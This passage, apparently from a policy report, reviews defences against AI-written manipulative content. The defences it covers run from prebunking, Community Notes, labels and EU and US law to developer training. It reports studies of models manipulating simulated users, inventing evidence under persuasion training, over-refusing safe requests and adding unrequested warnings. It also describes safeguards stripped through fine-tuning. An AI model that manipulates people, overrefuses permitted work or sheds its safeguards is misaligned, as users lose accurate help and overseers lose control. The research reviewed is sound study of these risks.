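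"Inoculation" aims more directly at emotional manipulation. It warns people about a tactic and shows them a harmless example, in the hope that they will recognise it later. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made short videos about tactics such as emotional language and scapegoating. They also ran two of the videos as YouTube adverts in a field test with about 22,600 users. Within a day of watching, viewers were about 5 percentage points more likely than other users to name the tactic correctly in a test question.

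A later field test found a much larger effect. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2025), van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to around 375,000 Instagram users in Britain. Viewers were 21 percentage points better than a control group at spotting manipulation in a headline, and the benefit lasted five months. However, only about 800 people answered the quiz that measured this, and people who choose to answer a quiz may also have paid more attention to the video.

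Teaching people to spot manipulation doesn't necessarily help them tell true from false. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies in which 7,286 people saw true and false headlines, with and without emotional manipulation. An inoculation video helped people identify the manipulation but didn't improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Combining the video with a prompt to think about accuracy did improve it, because people believed more of the true headlines.

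This fits the finding that emotional wording already lowers belief on average. Viewers learn to distrust such wording, which many of them distrusted before, but the lesson does not help them recognize a calmly worded false report, such as one saying that a dam has failed.

Inoculation applies to material that is manipulative but not false, which most measures miss. A viewer might recognise that a true story about one burglary is meant to make her afraid of a whole neighbourhood. But she might also start dismissing honest people who write with justified anger. Pennycook and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring because belief in true headlines rose with the combined treatment, but a campaign that used only the video would not have that benefit.

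### Community Notes

Community Notes add information to a post without removing it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of the notes' effect. In one, reposts dropped by 46% after a note appeared. In the other, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users would delete them. Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, which runs the programme, but other researchers produced the estimates.

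Community Notes often arrive late. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a median wait of 9.7 hours before anyone wrote a note (*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*). For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours to write a note and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9% of those notes.

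Delay can cancel most of a note's benefit. Suppose a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears. A 46% drop in the remaining reposts would reduce the total by only about 9%. Delay may matter more for posts that provoke outrage, because angry people seem to decide faster whether to share.

AI has increased the number of Community Notes on X. The platform has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, although human raters still decide which ones to display. A year later, the daily number of displayed notes from all writers was 86% higher. In June 2026, a single AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the displayed notes. Its notes took up only 22% of the ratings, partly because it withdraws notes that raters seem unlikely to approve.

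The Community Writer was also fairly quick. On posts where another writer had also proposed a note, its note came first 60% of the time, but that doesn't guarantee that it arrived before most readers had seen the post. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) lists speed and coverage as persistent problems. It also describes another attempt to improve the process, in which X's model Grok drafts a note and people suggest changes.

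Raters seem to like the AI notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among committed partisans, especially on the right. Raters described the AI notes as neutral and well sourced more often than the human notes, which fits the earlier finding that notes with negative language got worse ratings.

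But the AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. An AI writer does best when it can cite an established authority, as it can for a medical claim, and there may be no such source on a fake video that is an hour old.

Notes can help with some posts that are misleading but not false. A one-line note that the robbery took place in March 2020 would have been an ideal correction to the Gallup story. But a note effectively needs about ten ratings before it can appear, so the Community Writer avoids posts that few people will see. A local story like that one might never qualify, even though it may reach a large share of the people it concerns.

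A Community Note has nothing to correct when a post is accurate and complete. X's checks on AI note writers also favour notes that address a post's claims without adding opinion, which discourages notes that call a post's anger excessive.

Notes also don't seem to change the behavior of the people who receive them. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no clear drop in misleading posts after a correction. A producer who publishes hundreds of AI posts can therefore treat an occasional note as a minor setback.

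### Labels on AI content

Platforms can label posts as AI-generated, an option they like because it doesn't require them to judge whether a post is true or fair. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label saying "false".

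Suspicion doesn't necessarily make a message less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy, which moved their opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Telling people that an AI model had written the arguments made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. The label on the anti-smoking messages had a similar result.

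This makes sense for arguments, because a good reason to support a policy is just as good if a machine wrote it. But a video of a riot is evidence only if the riot happened, so a label should matter more for fake footage than for text. Even so, videos in the earlier deepfake experiments continued to influence people who had read a warning that they were fake.

AI labels at least cover emotional material that isn't false, provided the platform knows that AI made it. A system that looks for synthetic faces would probably miss YouTube's "ghost creators", whose presenters were real people. A calm, accurate AI-written article would also get the same label as a fabricated report of an atrocity, so the label would do little to help readers decide which one to doubt.

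### Money, accounts and political adverts

Platforms can reduce the incentive to make frightening videos for advertising revenue by cutting off that revenue. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that its payment rules exclude mass-produced and repetitive material, under a policy on "inauthentic content". The policy doesn't ban AI, but it could apply to a channel that produces hundreds of nearly identical stories of economic collapse, whether or not the stories are accurate.

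Enforcement seems to depend partly on outsiders. YouTube acted quickly against the ghost creators, but only after a journalist had reported on them. The owner of a removed channel can also open a new one, and AI makes the replacement videos very cheap to produce.

In 2023 Elon Musk said that X would no longer share advertising revenue for posts corrected by a Community Note. This makes falsehood less profitable, but posts that provoke outrage with accurate claims can still earn money. The rule also doesn't affect people whose money comes from elsewhere, such as creators paid by political groups.

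Platforms can also remove accounts that pretend to be independent while working together. Rules against this apply to behaviour, not content, so they can catch a network that spreads true but infuriating stories. The best evidence on mass removals comes from a slightly different group, about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation and that Twitter removed after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, found that misinformation then fell even among users who had followed those accounts and stayed on the site. Other things changed that month, including the presidency, so the removals may not explain the whole drop.

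Google and Meta require advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made or altered scenes in political adverts. Disclosure depends on advertisers' honesty, and most of the AI adverts in the Wesleyan count had no AI disclaimer. The count doesn't directly measure compliance with the companies' rules, because it included adverts that ran elsewhere and some that the rules may not require advertisers to label.

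Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the European Union in autumn 2025 because they considered its stricter transparency rules unworkable. Political advertisers can no longer pay to put an infuriating video in Facebook feeds there, but the same video can still reach those feeds as an ordinary post if people share it.

### The Digital Services Act in practice

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to services that at least a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. The companies that run these services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public debate and public security (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover or accept their binding promises to change. In August 2026, it added ChatGPT to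 the services under these rules, classifying it as a search engine.

The companies must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This gives people a choice, but the evidence that it changes opinions is weak. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on opinion. Stray and colleagues report that chronological feeds also had no effect on polarisation in an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram.

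The Commission has issued substantial fines, but not for spreading outrage. It fined X €120 million in late 2025, in part because X's blue checkmarks could mislead users about who was behind an account. *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (Euronews, 2026) reports a €200 million fine for the shopping site Temu. *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress* (Chávarri, 2026) reports that the Commission fined AliExpress, another shopping site, €550 million for failing to control sales of unsafe or illegal products.

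Meta's recent cases also have little to do with outrage. The European Commission has provisionally found that Meta failed to protect users from scam adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). It has also accepted Meta's commitments to make illegal content easier to report (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). Users can report a violent threat through such a system, but it doesn't cover lawful posts that make people furious.

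Enforcement also takes time and meets resistance. The case against X followed a two-year investigation. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. But X is still asking a court to annul the fine, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge.

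The case most relevant to outrage is against TikTok. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's main feed breaks the law by drawing people into "rabbit holes". The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

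Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators examined around 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that were lawful and within TikTok's own rules. They argue that videos that seem harmless one at a time can do damage through repetition. If the finding stands, regulators could try to make the same argument about a feed full of accurate but infuriating posts. They would need evidence of harm, though, and harm to public debate is harder to define and prove than harm to mental health, the basis of the Commission's case, where it could consult psychologists and psychiatrists.

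TikTok can still contest the finding. According to the Commission, refreshing the TikTok feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" loses its effect after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations more on what users say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch.

Ranking content by what users say they want to see might help someone who lingers on videos about dieting but wishes she didn't. It would probably do less to reduce political anger, because in Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, this kind of ranking left attacks on the other political side about as common as before.

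## What can AI developers and lawmakers do?

Developers can train models to refuse extreme persuasion, and some have nearly eliminated it in tests. But crude versions of this training also make models refuse harmless requests, and anyone who downloads a model can train it to comply again. Company rules on manipulation are still tentative. Google calls its threshold exploratory, and OpenAI has none. The European Union bans manipulative AI only when it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. In the United States, state laws on political deepfakes have conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech.

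### One paragraph, three customers

A campaigner, a novelist and a propagandist might all send a model the same request for a furious paragraph about a hospital that turned away a dying man. The campaigner's story is true, and the novelist's is openly fiction. The propagandist has made his up and plans to post it under 500 invented names in a town where the hospital is an election issue.

The harm depends on whether the message is false, whether it is posted under false names, which town it targets and how many copies are sent, and a model can't tell any of this from the request. If the model refuses everyone, it also turns away people with real grievances. Asking users for their reasons doesn't help much, because a propagandist can claim to be writing a novel.

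In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to refuse harmful political requests can also make it refuse safe ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda. Its refusal rate for such requests rose from 9% to 85%, but its refusal rate on 250 safe questions that merely sound dangerous also rose, from 2% to 74%.

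The researchers made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests by adding pairs of requests to its training data. Both requests in a pair were on the same subject, but one asked for manipulation and the other for something harmless. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the manipulative ones fell only from 92% to 88%.

That is a good tradeoff, but it works only because the two requests in a pair contain different information. If a propagandist asks for an angry paragraph and doesn't mention the 500 names, the model can't tell that the request is harmful.

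### Training a model to write differently

Developers can train a model to avoid manipulative techniques rather than to refuse requests. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked Llama 3.1 to write propaganda articles, and their own detector classed 77% of them as propaganda. They then trained the model on pairs of articles that argued for the same thesis, one in the style of propaganda and one not. The most effective training method reduced the share classed as propaganda to 10%. The average article went from 24 uses of techniques such as loaded language and appeals to fear to fewer than two.

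Written instructions were much less effective. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to produce propaganda and then asked it to write some, the detector flagged 99% of the articles as propaganda.

The training taught Llama to write more plainly, but not to reject a false thesis. More than half of the theses came from propaganda articles, and the model learned to argue for them calmly. Since emotional wording usually makes false claims less believable, a calm version of a false article could mislead more people than an outraged one. Jose and colleagues didn't test whether readers believed the articles.

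Avoiding bad tactics is harder for a model whose developer also rewards it for persuading. In the experiments with simulated prosecutors, Wei and colleagues first showed the models examples of honest persuasion. This improved the models' behavior initially, but the benefit faded as training rewarded them for persuading. Combining examples written by a stronger model with penalties for forbidden tactics worked best. It cut the use of those tactics by 72% in one model and 60% in the other, compared with 57% and 55% for penalties alone. The penalties worked better against coercion, such as pressing the juror to change his mind, than against distorting the evidence.

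Even harmless persuasion training may have side effects. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model trained only on benign examples of persuasion became more inclined to argue for harmful positions, even when it was not instructed to persuade. A company that trains a model to persuade, for example to sell gym memberships, should therefore also test it on unrelated subjects.

### Testing whether models refuse

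Models have often refused to help with a terrible act but agreed to talk someone else into it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 extreme topics, including violence and human trafficking. GPT-4o refused every request for direct help, but tried to persuade a simulated user in 59 of the 100. Its developers had apparently trained it to recognise requests for help with a crime, but not requests to advocate one.

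Newer models from two companies did far better. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on these topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it almost every time, compared with 35% of the time for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models now have successors. The results show that near-total refusal is achievable, and that a company's newer model can do worse than its predecessor.

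Requests on extreme topics are also easy for models to refuse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI.

Propagandists are more likely to ask for ordinary social media posts. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) collected claims that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets were spreading, and asked 17 models to write posts promoting them. The requests never mentioned propaganda or where the claims came from. As a check, it also asked for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-supported criticisms of China. The table shows how often selected models repeated or exaggerated the claim.

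| Model | State-backed claims | Uncontroversial facts | Criticisms of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Some of Claude Haiku 4.5's low score reflects general caution about politics, although it looks like the safest model from the first column alone. It often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, even to posts about plain facts, and the scoring counted this as weakening the claim. Kimi K3's low score is partly due to censorship, since the model was about as reluctant to criticise China as to spread state propaganda.

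Models that complied also differed in how much harm they added. Ministral 14B exaggerated the claim in 62% of its replies, for instance by inventing details. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and in 35% of its replies it removed most of what made the claim harmful.

The models had no web access, so they couldn't look up a week-old rumour. Quelle and colleagues also measured only whether the models would write the posts, not whether anyone would believe or share them.

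A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how it behaves once it agrees. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, with another model playing the target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks, but it made heavy use of deception, emotional manipulation and other unethical tactics in the ones it accepted. The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because they accepted different tasks and were scored only on those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the scoring.

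The researchers' results on harmless goals are more worrying, because there is no reason for a model to refuse those goals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had information about the target's weaknesses, its score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. Refusal training won't fix this, because the model is right to have these conversations. The developer has to train it to behave well during them.

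Researchers also have to read the whole reply, because a model can refuse a request at first and then help with it anyway. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that ChatGPT complied with 44% of 18 requests related to disinformation and censorship. In one case, it said it couldn't help with suppressing dissidents, then described how an AI system could identify protest organisers.

### Would training for accuracy help?

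The experiments on political opinions and conspiracy theories suggest that a developer can demand accuracy without weakening honest persuasion much. But teaching a model to recognise falsehoods isn't enough. Wei and colleagues found that their prosecutor models got worse at spotting their own inventions as persuasion training went on, and did worse still when questioned in the middle of a case, so some of the false claims looked more like mistakes than lies. After the researchers trained them to tell real evidence from invented evidence, the models did so almost perfectly but still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

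Penalties, by contrast, reduced the bad tactics but didn't significantly improve the models' ability to spot made-up claims. Developers who want accurate persuasion should therefore reward accuracy in what the model tells people, rather than assume that a model able to spot made-up claims will avoid making them.

Accuracy would help most against invented dangers, such as the killing in Bridgeton. It would do little about anger or fear based on true but selective facts.

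### Scanning outputs and watching accounts

Developers can use a second model to check everything their main model writes and block whatever looks manipulative. A detector that Jose and colleagues built agreed closely with human experts about which articles were propaganda, but it was poor at telling an appeal to fear from a factual report of something frightening. For example, it flagged a sentence about many people wondering, after an earthquake in Alaska, when a major quake would hit the west coast. It also labeled "praying for our state" as flag-waving.

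False alarms matter more when propaganda is rare. The detector wrongly flagged about 14% of the ordinary articles that Llama wrote. Suppose a scanner with that error rate catches 99% of propaganda, and 100 of every 10,000 political texts are propaganda. It will catch 99 of them but also flag 1,386 innocent texts, so only about one flag in 15 will be right. A company could use those flags to decide which accounts to examine, but blocking every flagged text would anger its customers.

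Developers can detect manipulation more easily by reviewing all of an account's requests together. One request for an angry complaint about a hospital reveals little, but 500 requests for the same complaint, each in the voice of a different resident, suggest an attempt to fake public outrage. Developers can also look for accounts that share payment details or send the same instructions.

OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation in October 2026 even though each of the operatives' articles looked authentic on its own, which is evidence that this method can work. Its main weakness, which the case also shows, is that investigators often discover an operation after it has published some of its material. Operators can also split their work between several companies, so that none sees the whole pattern. And the method requires companies to examine what their customers write, including campaigners with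 good reasons to want privacy.

### What the companies promise

Google has the most specific rule. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google must show that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

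Google's manipulation threshold applies to changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". It therefore fits a chatbot that talks someone into a ruinous decision better than a model that writes 10,000 angry posts for other people to read. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it to change. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, because manipulation causes harm slowly and society has other defences.

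Asked about the danger, a DeepMind representative said the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). King writes that DeepMind also based its tests of Gemini 3 Pro on methods from its manipulation studies. In those tests, the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models did, but there was no clear evidence that it succeeded more often.

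Kowal and colleagues report in their retest that the odds of changing someone's belief were on average roughly double those with Gemini 2.5, but the test was too small to tell whether the increase was real. A company that releases a model because a small test found no significant effect may have failed to detect one.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main dangers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it and limited tracking to risks that are "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

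The announcement doesn't say which of the criteria persuasion fails. The last is the most likely, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. In the British experiments, most of the chatbots' effect disappeared within months. But an election can't be rerun when voters change their minds again, so some of the harm could be permanent.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's further argument that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and calls the case for removal "entirely unpersuasive". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral in Fortune (2025), suggesting that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

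OpenAI's policy documents have since begun to cover manipulation again, mainly because of European rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and mentions influence operations and election interference. It defines levels of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before it. That is reasonable for propaganda, where the harm depends on what people do with the text, but less convincing for a chatbot that is unusually good at frightening its own users. A company can test for that ability before release, as DeepMind has done.

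Anthropic's rules come closest to addressing the problem of the angry paragraph. Its usage policy used to ban campaign and lobbying material in general. In August 2025 the company announced narrower rules allowing ordinary political writing but banning deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. Under these rules, the hospital campaigner could get her paragraph and the man with 500 false names would be in violation, though Anthropic would still have to notice the false names to enforce them. In its 2024 policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but set no threshold, saying nobody understood the capability well enough.

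Competition could weaken all of these promises. Google's framework lets the company count a model's added risk as low if other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. Each policy makes sense for one company, but together they give the least careful developer considerable influence over the safeguards other companies use.

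### Models that anyone can download

A company can monitor and suspend people who use its own service, but not people who download a model and run it on their own computers. Those people can also retrain the model, and the British experiments showed that retraining could make a small version of Llama about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that inexpensive training on persuasive text made a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, significantly better at changing attitudes.

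Keeping a model private isn't complete protection either. In a 2025 paper, Kowal and colleagues used OpenAI's own service for customising models to remove GPT-4o's safeguards. Across five kinds of extreme topic, the model refused between 9% and 39% of requests to persuade before the change and at most 2% afterwards.

Safeguards on commercial models are still useful. The Iranian operatives used ChatGPT although they could have downloaded a model, presumably because ChatGPT was easier to use or wrote better. Safeguards make propaganda harder to produce, and they protect ordinary users from being manipulated by the chatbots they already use. But they can't keep persuasive AI away from a determined group with modest technical skills, so other defences have to target what that group does next, such as opening accounts and buying adverts.

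### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To fall under the main ban, a system must meet several conditions:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
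- people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that invents a threat to a pensioner's savings and persuades her to transfer them would probably meet every condition, while an AI-written post that uses accurate facts to make people furious about a tax would probably meet none. The false robbery alarm in Gallup is harder to classify because its date was misleading, but a shopper who drives to another town for groceries has probably not suffered significant harm.

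The harm condition keeps ordinary advertising and political argument outside the ban, and the Act's preamble also protects them to some extent. The condition also makes the ban hard to use against systems that provoke political outrage, because each reader may be only slightly worse off and any damage is to public debate. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it has the same harm condition.

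The Act doesn't require proof that anyone intended the harm, since a harmful effect can be enough. It could therefore apply to a system that has learned to provoke outrage because its developer rewards engagement. But the word "purposefully" may not cover such a system, because its developer may never have chosen a manipulative technique.

Experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Developers who sign it agree to assess their most capable models for four specified systemic risks, without waiting for someone to misuse the models. One of these risks is harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

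Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act requires all developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. The Code led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list, but neither the Code nor OpenAI's document defines how much manipulation is too much.

### American deepfake laws

American states have mostly regulated fake videos and recordings of candidates. Texas made it a crime in 2019 to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. Minnesota also has a ban, which X challenged in court in 2025. Most other states with such laws require only a disclaimer.

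California tried to go further in 2024 with two laws. One banned materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first law for violating the First Amendment and the second for conflicting with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post.

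Under the First Amendment, a political statement doesn't lose its protection just because it is false. A state that wants to restrict one generally has to show that its rule is narrow and that nothing milder would work. Opponents of deepfake laws say a milder remedy is usually enough because the candidate can respond, as Talarico did in Texas. Supporters reply that a candidate can't respond in time to a fake that appears the night before the vote, which is why some laws apply only close to an election.

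Disclaimers restrict speech less than bans do, but they also cause problems. Kohls objected that the label California required would have filled his screen, and a parody loses much of its point if it has to be labeled as one.

None of these laws restricts appeals to anger or fear in themselves. A campaign can use real footage and a furious but accurate script written entirely by AI without breaking any of them. A law against angry messages would be much less likely to survive in an American court, because officials would have to decide which political anger was excessive, often when it was aimed at them.
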